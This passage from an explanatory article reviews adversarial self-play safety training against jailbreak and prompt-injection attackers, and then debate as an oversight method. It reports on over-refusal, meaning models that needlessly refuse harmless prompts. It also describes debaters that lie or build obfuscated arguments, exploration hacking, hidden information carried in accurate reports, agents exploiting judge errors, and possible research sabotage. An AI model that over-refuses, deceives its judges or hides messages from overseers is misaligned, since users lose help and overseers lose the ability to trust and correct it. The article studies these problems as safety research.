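| Harmless | Answers harmlessly | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmless | Refuses | h − f | −h + f |

Both roles also get a small reward for following the required format, and the attacker gets more if its prompt stays as harmful or harmless as the original. Liu and colleagues treat these extra terms as limits on which strategies the players may use, and argue that the theorem then applies unchanged. However, the proof relies on the strategy of refusing everything, which is ruled out because one of the limits forbids refusing harmless prompts. The proof would instead need a strategy that never answers harmfully and never refuses a harmless prompt, which is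 the behavior the training is meant to produce.

*CHASE* (2026) trains the defender only on harmful prompts. The stated reason is that the starting model already handled harmless prompts well, so they provided almost no training signal. Any refusal scores higher than compliance, and refusals earn a bonus for giving a reason and pointing the user to safe information. The bonus should make refusals more useful, but the payoff would not change if the model also began refusing harmless prompts.

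### What self-play achieved

Self-RedTeam made models much safer at a small cost in needless refusals. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, the share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts, fell from 74.2% to 37.2%. The model's compliance with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. A defender that trained on fixed prompts instead of a learning attacker still answered 50.5% of the harmful prompts. (Both defenders also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve their general abilities.)

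The attacker also benefited from a changing opponent. When it trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic, whereas in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

Some other training methods led to severe over-refusal, which a single test could easily have missed. Liu and colleagues used two tests of harmless prompts. XSTest contains plain questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, while the harmless part of WildJailbreak contains prompts built like attacks. After training with a version of Self-RedTeam without private reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 98.5% of the XSTest questions but only 52.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts. After training with LLM-LAT, a rival method, the same Llama model complied with 82.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts but only 0.4% of the XSTest questions.

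### When the attacker wins by causing nonsense

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that a strictly zero-sum payoff lets the attacker win too easily, by getting the defender to produce gibberish. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. The defender then gets little practice against real jailbreaks.

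Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker the opposite goal from the defender instead of the negative of the defender's score. When a request is harmful, the defender earns more for deflecting it, which means offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker earns more if the defender complies. When a request is harmless, the defender earns more for complying, and the attacker earns more if the defender deflects. A gibberish response achieves neither of the attacker's goals.

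How far this objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its classifier labels gibberish. If it labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, a defender that answers a harmless prompt with gibberish earns the full h + f. The attacker then gains nothing by eliciting gibberish with harmless prompts, but the reward doesn't discourage the defender from producing it.

AdvGame also uses separate models for attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks can't be a fully safe defender. In their tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 69.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts before either method was applied, 41.1% after Self-RedTeam and 8.5% after AdvGame. It answered 100%, 98.4% and 94.4% of the harmless prompts, respectively.

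The payoffs explain at most part of that difference. AdvGame generates its training examples with a running average of each model's recent parameters, which steadies training much as averaging over old versions did in rock-paper-scissors. Without it, the share of harmful answers rose to 49.5%, higher than for Self-RedTeam. AdvGame's judge also compares answers in pairs, and having it score them one at a time raised the share to 30.8%. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam used a similar training algorithm and individual scores but kept the swapped goals and separate models. Its share was 22.3%. Swapping the goals may therefore have helped, but no experiment isolates its effect.

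AdvGame did not prevent over-refusal either. When Paulus and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. They attribute the drop to a weak attacker that produced too few harmless prompts resembling attacks. If they are right, a defender needs a capable attacker to learn when to answer as well as when to refuse.

### Rewarding a second agent for improvements

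In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the attacker with an adviser. A conversation agent answers a prompt, and a feedback agent labels the answer as unsafe, as a needless refusal or as satisfactory. If the feedback agent finds a fault, it writes advice, and the conversation agent revises its answer. Both agents remain in use after training.

The conversation agent earns 1 if a judge model finds its answer neither unsafe nor needlessly refusing, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent earns the difference its advice makes:

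improvement = payoff of the revised answer − payoff of the first answer

Zhang and colleagues call this a positive-sum game, because both agents gain when the answer gets better. The feedback agent's full reward has two more parts:

α × improvement × label + λ × label + γ × format

The label term is 1 if the feedback agent's diagnosis matches the judge's and 0 otherwise. The format term is 1 if a program can read the agent's output. The Greek letters are weights. Only the feedback agent learns in the first stage of training. In the second stage, both agents learn and λ is zero.

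Multiplying the improvement by the label keeps the diagnoses accurate. They were inaccurate when the researchers left this step out. But the multiplication also means that the second stage does not penalize needless advice. The feedback agent can spoil a good answer only after wrongly diagnosing a fault, and the label is then 0, which cancels the penalty of −1. Even so, the trained agent gave advice on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 42.6% before training, perhaps because the first stage had already rewarded it for correct diagnoses.

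Zhang and colleagues compared the method with six baselines, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The averages cover three tests for harmful answers and two for needless refusals.

| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, average | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
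| Reinforcement learning, one agent | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| The same with a safety filter | 7.3% | 5.3% | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Original model, told its fault by the judge | 10.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 16.6% |
| The Alignment Waltz | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The safety filter, a separate model that replaces suspect answers with refusals, reduced harmful answers but increased needless refusals both times. Training a single agent with the conversation agent's payoff cut the average rate of needless refusals from 25.7% to 8.6%, and adding the feedback agent lowered it only to 7.6%. Most of the reduction in needless refusals therefore came from a payoff that counts both kinds of mistake. The feedback agent had a larger effect on harmful answers, which fell from 12.2% to 3.7%.

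The improvement rule seems to matter as well. When the researchers instead rewarded the feedback agent for the quality of the final answer, harmful answers averaged 8.4%, although needless refusals fell slightly, to 6.7%. Under that rule the agent also earns credit when the first answer was already good, so the reward is a weaker measure of whether its advice helped.

### The case for a hostile attacker

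The Alignment Waltz trained on a fixed set of attack prompts and did not reward either agent for finding a new way to make the system fail. A hostile attacker, by contrast, keeps searching for weaknesses after the defender has learned to handle the known ones. Both of the paper's agents also gain if the judge wrongly approves an answer, so they have a shared incentive to exploit its errors, unlike the players in a zero-sum contest.

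Several experiments suggest that this search is worthwhile. When Paulus and colleagues stopped their attacker from improving, the defender's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak roughly doubled, from 8.5% to 16.6%. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same defender against a smaller and a larger attacker. The larger one reduced harmful answers on that test from 31.7% to 21.2%, but compliance with the harmless prompts also fell, from 95.6% to 88.8%, even though the defender earned a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless requests. A stronger attacker may therefore require a larger penalty for refusal.

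OpenAI has tried the hostile approach on the largest scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that used about as much computing power as the company spends on reinforcement learning for one of its main models. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. It earns a reward if the agent follows the planted instructions, but nothing if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing files that a real attacker couldn't reach. The defender has to resist the attack and also finish its user's task, so an agent that stops working whenever something looks suspicious loses reward.

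In controlled experiments, defenders improved faster and became more robust when their attackers kept learning than when the attackers were frozen. An attacker with only one opponent often settled on a narrow range of attacks, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many different defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attacker settle on a narrow range, and they suspect this left their defender weak against unfamiliar jailbreaks.

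OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its model GPT-5.6. In a later exercise with scenarios kept out of training, GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against that model. Testing with attacks from another source is also useful, because GPT-5.6 had already trained against GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition, though those attacks targeted older models.

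A designer could use both a hostile attacker and a helpful adviser. The attacker would supply the prompts on which a conversation agent and a feedback agent train together, and would earn points when the revised answer is still harmful or is a needless refusal. Zhang and colleagues did not test this combination.

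## The debate game and the argument that it rewards honesty

Contests between attackers and defenders need a judge that can recognise a harmful answer or a needless refusal. Other answers are harder to judge. For example, a person who asks an AI system whether a thousand-page proof is correct may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, even after reading the system's reasons. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions like this.

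### The rules of the game

In the simplest version, two AI systems, whom researchers usually call Alice and Bob, play as follows:

1. Both receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The payoffs are zero-sum, so each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

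The judge's instructions could be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Both debaters can be copies of one model that learns through self-play. Because human judges are too expensive to decide every debate, Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

The rules differ from those of a courtroom or a school debate. Nobody assigns the debaters a side, so neither has to defend an answer it believes to be false. A debater can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points, which keeps debates short. Human judges may find this rule unnatural, because after hearing one misleading point refuted, they may still believe another, more appealing one.

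Debate in this sense is a way of training a model, which can then answer questions without an opponent or a judge. Other researchers use the word for a technique that improves answers without training, a distinction that Kenton and colleagues also draw. In that technique, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found that most of the benefit comes from the vote. Across seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 72.1% when it answered alone, 76.9% when five copies voted without discussion, and 73.8% in the best of nine discussion formats. The copies were not rewarded for beating each other, so the result is not evidence against debate as a training method.

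### Narrowing a dispute to one fact

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the problem of counting prime numbers. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16, and the judge can add and test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test all 16. The correct answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. In each round, she must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half to dispute.

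| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Truth | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 primes in 1–8 and 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 1 prime in 9–12 and 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 prime in 13–14 and 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime and 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts is false, and Bob can choose that half. If she had answered 6 and divided it truthfully, he would have had no false count to choose. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 rounds, and the judge still tests only one number.

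Everyday questions are harder to divide so neatly. In another of the proposal's examples, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have forgotten about the passport or not know about the faster service.

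This debate leaves out most of what matters about the choice, such as the beaches and the weather. It follows one line of argument, and a debater who switches to another line loses. If Alice drops Alaska and proposes Hawaii, Bob should win, since Bali was enough to refute her original answer. The outcome is informative only if both debaters have chosen their best arguments, just as one game of Go shows which opening was better only if both players are strong.

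### Why honesty might win

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater facing a capable opponent will usually earn more by telling the truth, and training will make truthful answers more common. This argument has four premises:

1. A false answer is harder to defend than to expose.
2. The opponent is able to expose it and gains by doing so.
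3. The judge can correctly settle the small point on which the debate ends.
4. Training produces debaters that play well enough for the other premises to matter.

Lies may be hard to defend because they have to fit with everything else the judge can learn. OpenAI built a game for people in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice truthfully says that the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win informal games, even though Irving's group usually gave the liar time to think by limiting how fast the judge could ask for information.

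Checking a pixel can settle a dispute about its colour, but players who agree about every pixel can still disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or fur. Some false arguments also contain a flaw that neither player can find with reasonable effort. These obfuscated arguments directly challenge the premise that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Self-play matches each debater with an opponent of roughly equal ability, and the zero-sum payoff gives that opponent a reason to attack the debater's claims. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but the two could then earn this by agreeing on a consistent lie.

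People may not be able to judge the final point. They tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, a habit psychologists call belief bias. On technical subjects, they may also have to check a step whose terms they don't understand. Irving and colleagues think this is sometimes possible, since a person can see that a conclusion follows from three agreed statements without knowing the mathematics behind them. But a debater could change the meaning of a term partway through an argument, and a judge who sees only the last step would miss the change.

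That last problem comes from Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The developer would have to show that:

- debate training has come close to an equilibrium;
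- a model at that equilibrium rarely gives wrong answers;
- continued training keeps errors rare while the agent is in use; and
- the agent's work can tolerate the errors that remain.

Buhl and colleagues do not think a developer could make a strong case of this kind yet. A major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A debater might, for example, never use a good counterargument so that people don't learn of it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further, much as researchers did to find KataGo's weakness. If the frozen debater's payoff hardly falls, its opponent probably had little room to improve.

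Ordinary training failures could also keep debate from rewarding honesty. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a version that starts lying again. Continuing to train against old opponents may help, as it did in StarCraft. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that each dishonest strategy has a winning reply.

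Even if all four premises hold, a truthful debater may have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, so a debater can choose a set that also serves a hidden purpose. In their mathematical example, a debater called Alice has to report a series of probabilities. She shifts each one by an amount too small to make her lose the debate, and the shifts carry information about an unrelated matter. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even though the verdict is correct and every report is accurate enough to pass a check.

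### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues use it to study how far a debate could extend the range of questions a judge can settle. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computing power. The questions H can settle depend on who helps it.

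| Help for the judge | The answer to question q is yes if | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One system supplies x | There is an x that makes H accept | NP |
| Alice supplies x, then Bob supplies y | There is an x that makes H accept for every y | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for a polynomial number of turns | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that makes H accept | PSPACE |

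NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as sudoku, even if they are hard to find. A judge who directly checks a single system's answer can handle only these problems. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, as well as problems that seem harder, such as perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

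Two small formulas show what the opponent adds. The variables x and y can each be true or false. Alice chooses x first and wants the judge to accept. Bob then chooses y and wants the judge to reject.

- Formula A: there is an x such that, for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y).
- Formula B: there is an x such that, for every y, (x or y) and (not x or not y).

| Alice's x | Bob's y | Judge's result for A | Judge's result for B |
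|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Accept | Reject |
| True | False | Accept | Accept |
| False | True | Reject | Accept |
| False | False | Reject | Reject |

Formula A is true because Alice can choose x = true, and the judge then accepts whichever y Bob chooses. Formula B is false because the judge accepts only if x and y differ, and Bob can always copy Alice's choice. If Alice chose both values, she could get B accepted too by setting x = true and y = false. Because Bob chooses y, the judge can test a claim about every y by checking only one.

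A judge could easily check all four rows of this table. With 60 variables there would be more than 10¹⁸ rows, but a debate would take only 60 moves and the judge would still evaluate the formula only once.

The result is an analogy, as Irving and colleagues stress, and it assumes that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later relaxed the assumption about computing power. It requires that an honest debater be able to win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with no such limit.

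The judge may also need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation. Bob either accepts them all or points to one he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of about a million elementary logical steps, the judge reads at most 23 bits: 20 to learn which step Bob means, one for its result and two for its inputs. They prove that whenever a polynomial-time judge can settle a problem by a debate of polynomial length, some debate settles it with the judge reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length. Because the verdict depends on a single step, a judge who gets that step wrong gives the wrong verdict on the whole computation.

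### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They first trained it on random pixels from the digits' bright strokes, then froze its weights. It correctly identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

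Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and both named their digits at the start. They then took turns revealing one bright pixel each, until the judge had seen six (or four, in the shorter version). The judge gave every digit a score based on those pixels, and the debater whose digit scored higher won.

A search program, not a trained model, chose the debaters' moves by simulating 10,000 continuations for each move and running the judge on the results. For each image, the honest debater faced a liar defending each of the nine wrong digits in turn, and it got credit only if it won all nine debates. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

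| Pixels | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar names a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |

The middle column is more comparable to the judge's unaided score, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both. Debate with an honest player also improved the judge's score there, but much of the improvement in the last column depended on requiring the liar to commit to one answer.

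The player who moved second had an advantage. With six pixels and named digits, the honest player won 90.4% of the time when the liar started and 87.4% when the honest player started. Successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, probably because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment supports the idea that selected evidence favours the truth, at least for images of digits, which tend to contain more convincing evidence for the right digit than for a wrong one. It cannot show that the same is true of arguments in language, because sentences, unlike revealed pixels, can be false, ambiguous or true but misleading. The debaters knew more than the judge but did not have to reason better. Each had a fixed role, honest or dishonest, and full access to the judge while planning its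 moves, so the experiment did not test whether training would lead a model to choose honesty. Later experiments with written debates and human or AI judges have had mixed results.

### When a debate is too short for the truth

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalized the pixel game into a mathematical model. In the model, the world is a long list of features, and the correct answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, then they take turns revealing N features each. They cannot lie about a feature, on the assumption that the opponent would point out the lie and the judge would check it.

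The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each feature revealed, but ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. At the end, the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's belief wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from that belief.

The correct answer wins if it depends on N features or fewer, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If it depends on even one more, the result can be almost completely wrong. Suppose the question is whether a machine passed all three of its safety checks, and the judge thinks it had a 10% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. The machine did pass all three, so the correct answer is 1. An honest debater can show every result if each side has three turns, but if each has two, it can show only two results while its opponent reveals irrelevant features.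 The judge's belief then ends at 0.1, the chance of passing the unseen check. Both debaters can predict this, so both do best by answering 0.1.

Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs more evidence than the other. They also describe unstable debates. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of checks succeeded, each newly revealed success reverses the answer. A judge that considers success unlikely will expect no further successes, so its belief that the answer is yes will swing between near 0 and near 1 with each one revealed, and the last speaker can decide the result.

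A dishonest debater can also use up its opponent's turns by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The passport objection in the holiday debate took one statement to raise and one to answer. If the answer had taken three, the honest side might have run out of turns before returning to its main point.

Kovařík and Carey suggest detecting bad debates by reversing the order of the speakers. In their model, if the reversal changes the judge's final belief by 0.4 under optimal play, the debate can be wrong by at least 0.2. But a debate can pass this test and still be unsound. In the example of the three safety checks, the judge's belief ends at 0.1 whoever speaks first, which is wrong by 0.9.

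When each piece of evidence bears on the answer independently, the judge can add up the strengths of the arguments on each side, measured as changes in the logarithm of the odds. Each debater then does best by presenting its strongest arguments, and the order of speaking makes no difference. A short debate can still favour the side with a few strong arguments when the other side's many weak ones outweigh them in total. Suppose one side has a single argument of strength 3 and the other has ten of strength 1. A judge who starts at even odds and hears at most two arguments from each side will get 3 − 2 = 1 and favour the first side, although all the evidence together comes to 3 − 10 = −7, which favours the second.

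The model's debaters can reveal individual facts, but they can't make a broad claim, such as a total, and then defend whichever part of it the opponent disputes. Such claims made the debate about primes so efficient, and Kovařík and Carey think they are probably critical to debate's success. Without them, the model's guarantee for a count of the primes up to a million would require each debater to have a million turns, instead of the 20 rounds needed when the debaters repeatedly halve the range.

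## Rules for breaking a claim into checkable parts

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob could count the primes in each half of the range and see which of Alice's totals was wrong. The judge could then settle a large claim by checking one small part of it. Researchers call it decomposition when debaters replace a claim with smaller claims whose truth settles the larger one. Decomposition lets a judge rule on very long arguments, but only if someone can show the judge a false part.

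### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), report experiments in which people debated physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned carefully but had missed at least one easy physics question. Several dishonest tactics turned out to have a remedy. Some debaters used a term ambiguously and settled on its meaning later, so the rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when the term first came up. (With human players, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.)

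The payoffs also had to change. Suppose an event has a 98% chance of happening. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever came closer to what happened, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which a debater earns the most on average by reporting the true probability.

They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither side can find with a reasonable amount of work. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. A number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits her claim into two smaller ones, that there is no factor below some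 number X and that there is none between X and the square root. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he has to guess which, because if he could reliably tell, he could factor the number. Alice then splits the range he picks, and they repeat this for about a thousand rounds, until only one candidate is left. The judge tests it and almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, so Alice wins.

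Making Bob as capable as Alice doesn't help, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She only has to choose claims that are hard for both of them, and if both improve, she can choose harder ones. This problem didn't arise in the comparison with complexity theory because the debaters there had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. Alice picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that seems as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false (the first if A is false, the second if A is true). She can defend each one in the same way with a new statement. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, each equally likely to be the single false one. A judge who checks one at random has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong.

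The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Two honest arguments from the physics debates already had about 30 claims each when the debaters had expanded less than half of the reasoning. The largest disagreement over any of the final claims was between about 100% and 96%. A dishonest critic can say that such an argument must have a flaw somewhere, just as an honest critic can say about an obfuscated one.

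The RSA example is easier than this, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that it would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that failing to find a factor proves little because factoring is hard. In physics, an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many similar problems, which is hard to convey to a judge. The evidence for this is informal, since Barnes and Christiano do not report how often the tactic worked and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

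They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its errors, so the argument must either be small or remain correct unless many of its parts are wrong.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by forbidding Alice to leave anything out:

1. Alice writes down her whole argument in steps that a person could judge.
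2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Bob wins if it is wrong, and Alice wins otherwise.

Bob can check every step himself, so he can find the error in any false argument. If the argument takes T steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. After training, a developer could run the debate without a human judge and trust Alice's answer whenever Bob raises no objection.

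The guarantee assumes that both debaters can predict how a person would judge any step. Because people disagree, another version of the protocol has Alice state probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in one study's method. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

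Small errors in these probabilities could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore requires that changing every probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by no more than Kε, for some constant K. The number of human judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even so, with the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, although a practical version could presumably use a rougher estimate.

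Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest side plays well. For a computation of s elementary steps, it is at most log₂ s + 3, so the judge needs to read at most 23 bits to check a million steps and 43 bits to check a trillion.

Not much improvement is possible. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the previous ones, has at most 2^ℓ places to look. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must therefore read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

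These figures cover only reading, and Alice still has to write every step. In another of the paper's protocols, nobody writes out the computation. The debaters work backward from the result to a single input, taking turns pointing to the intermediate value they consider responsible, and the judge reads only the path they took. The path can be short, but the honest debater has to know which intermediate values are right, and neither debater knows this when the argument is obfuscated.

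Writing everything out may also take too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up to the work on doubly-efficient debate, considers an AI that solves a problem through shortcuts no person can judge directly. If the solution takes 1,000 such steps, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, the full argument has about a million steps. If Alice explains only the step that Bob disputes, she writes about 2,000. But Bob may not know which step is wrong, and then he can expose the error only by having her explain them all, which again takes about a million steps.

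The same article discusses letting Bob give Alice a related problem whose answer he already knows. In the RSA case, for example, he could multiply two large primes and ask her to find them. If she fails, the judge learns to give little weight to her claim to have found no factors. This method works only for some kinds of problem.

### Letting the critic give probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Bob estimates how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong.

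1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into q smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. A trusted random process draws a "true" or "false" for each smaller claim from Bob's probabilities. An agreed rule determines whether the larger claim would then be true.
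5. Alice chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debate returns to step 2. At the lowest level, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low or too high, and the judge's verdict on the claim replaces the random draw.

The payoffs are zero-sum. With k levels still to go, Alice receives

s × (v − p) / ρᵏ

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the draw (or, at the lowest level, the judge) makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The value of s is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The designer chooses ρ, and the stakes grow by that factor at each level. Alice also receives a small starting reward if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

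To see how this handles obfuscation, suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten steps that all have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is false, and gives the whole claim a probability of 0 and each step 0.9. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she picks a step and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, before scaling by the stakes. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero. She also misses the starting reward, which she could have earned with an honest answer.

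Bob might instead give false estimates to defeat an honest Alice. At some level, either his estimates become accurate and contradict his earlier ones, or the judge contradicts him. Alice can gain from that contradiction, and the growing stakes are meant to make this gain exceed her earlier losses.

This works only if small errors can't add up too quickly. Suppose all ten of Alice's steps are true, but Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the whole claim but off by only 0.1 on each step. If he does this at every level, his error shrinks to a tenth of its size each time. With ρ = 4, the stakes only quadruple at each level, so after a few levels Alice has little left to win.

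The theorem therefore requires the honest argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if the probability of each smaller claim is off by at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A conclusion that needs all ten steps to be true is stable only for ρ of at least 10. A majority vote with two thirds in favour is stable for ρ = 4.

The paper proves two bounds for a debate with d levels. If Alice can give a stable argument and answer all the smaller claims correctly, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, some Bob of limited size can hold her average payoff to about that amount multiplied by her share of correct answers. With ρ = 4 and three levels, always being right then earns her only about 1/256 more than always being wrong, where the final round's stake is 1.

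Alice earns little from an unstable argument, even if it is correct. This keeps the protocol safe but makes it less useful. Long mathematical proofs, for example, are usually unstable because they depend on every step. The paper suggests using a proof-checking program for mathematical claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. For software, Alice would have to provide enough tests that her code still looked sound even if Bob doubted some of them.

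Barnes's original problem was to tell good long arguments from obfuscated ones, but prover-estimator debate can reject both. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a post introducing the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which nobody could do in practice because computing the truth would take too long. The bound on his size grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims. That factor is 128 for two claims and more than ten billion for ten. Three researchers also found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, caused by its definition of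 stability, and helped to correct it.

### Letting the critic object to a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable arguments with simpler rules. Before the debate, the designer sets a limit, ρ, on how easily a few errors may overturn a conclusion. At each level:

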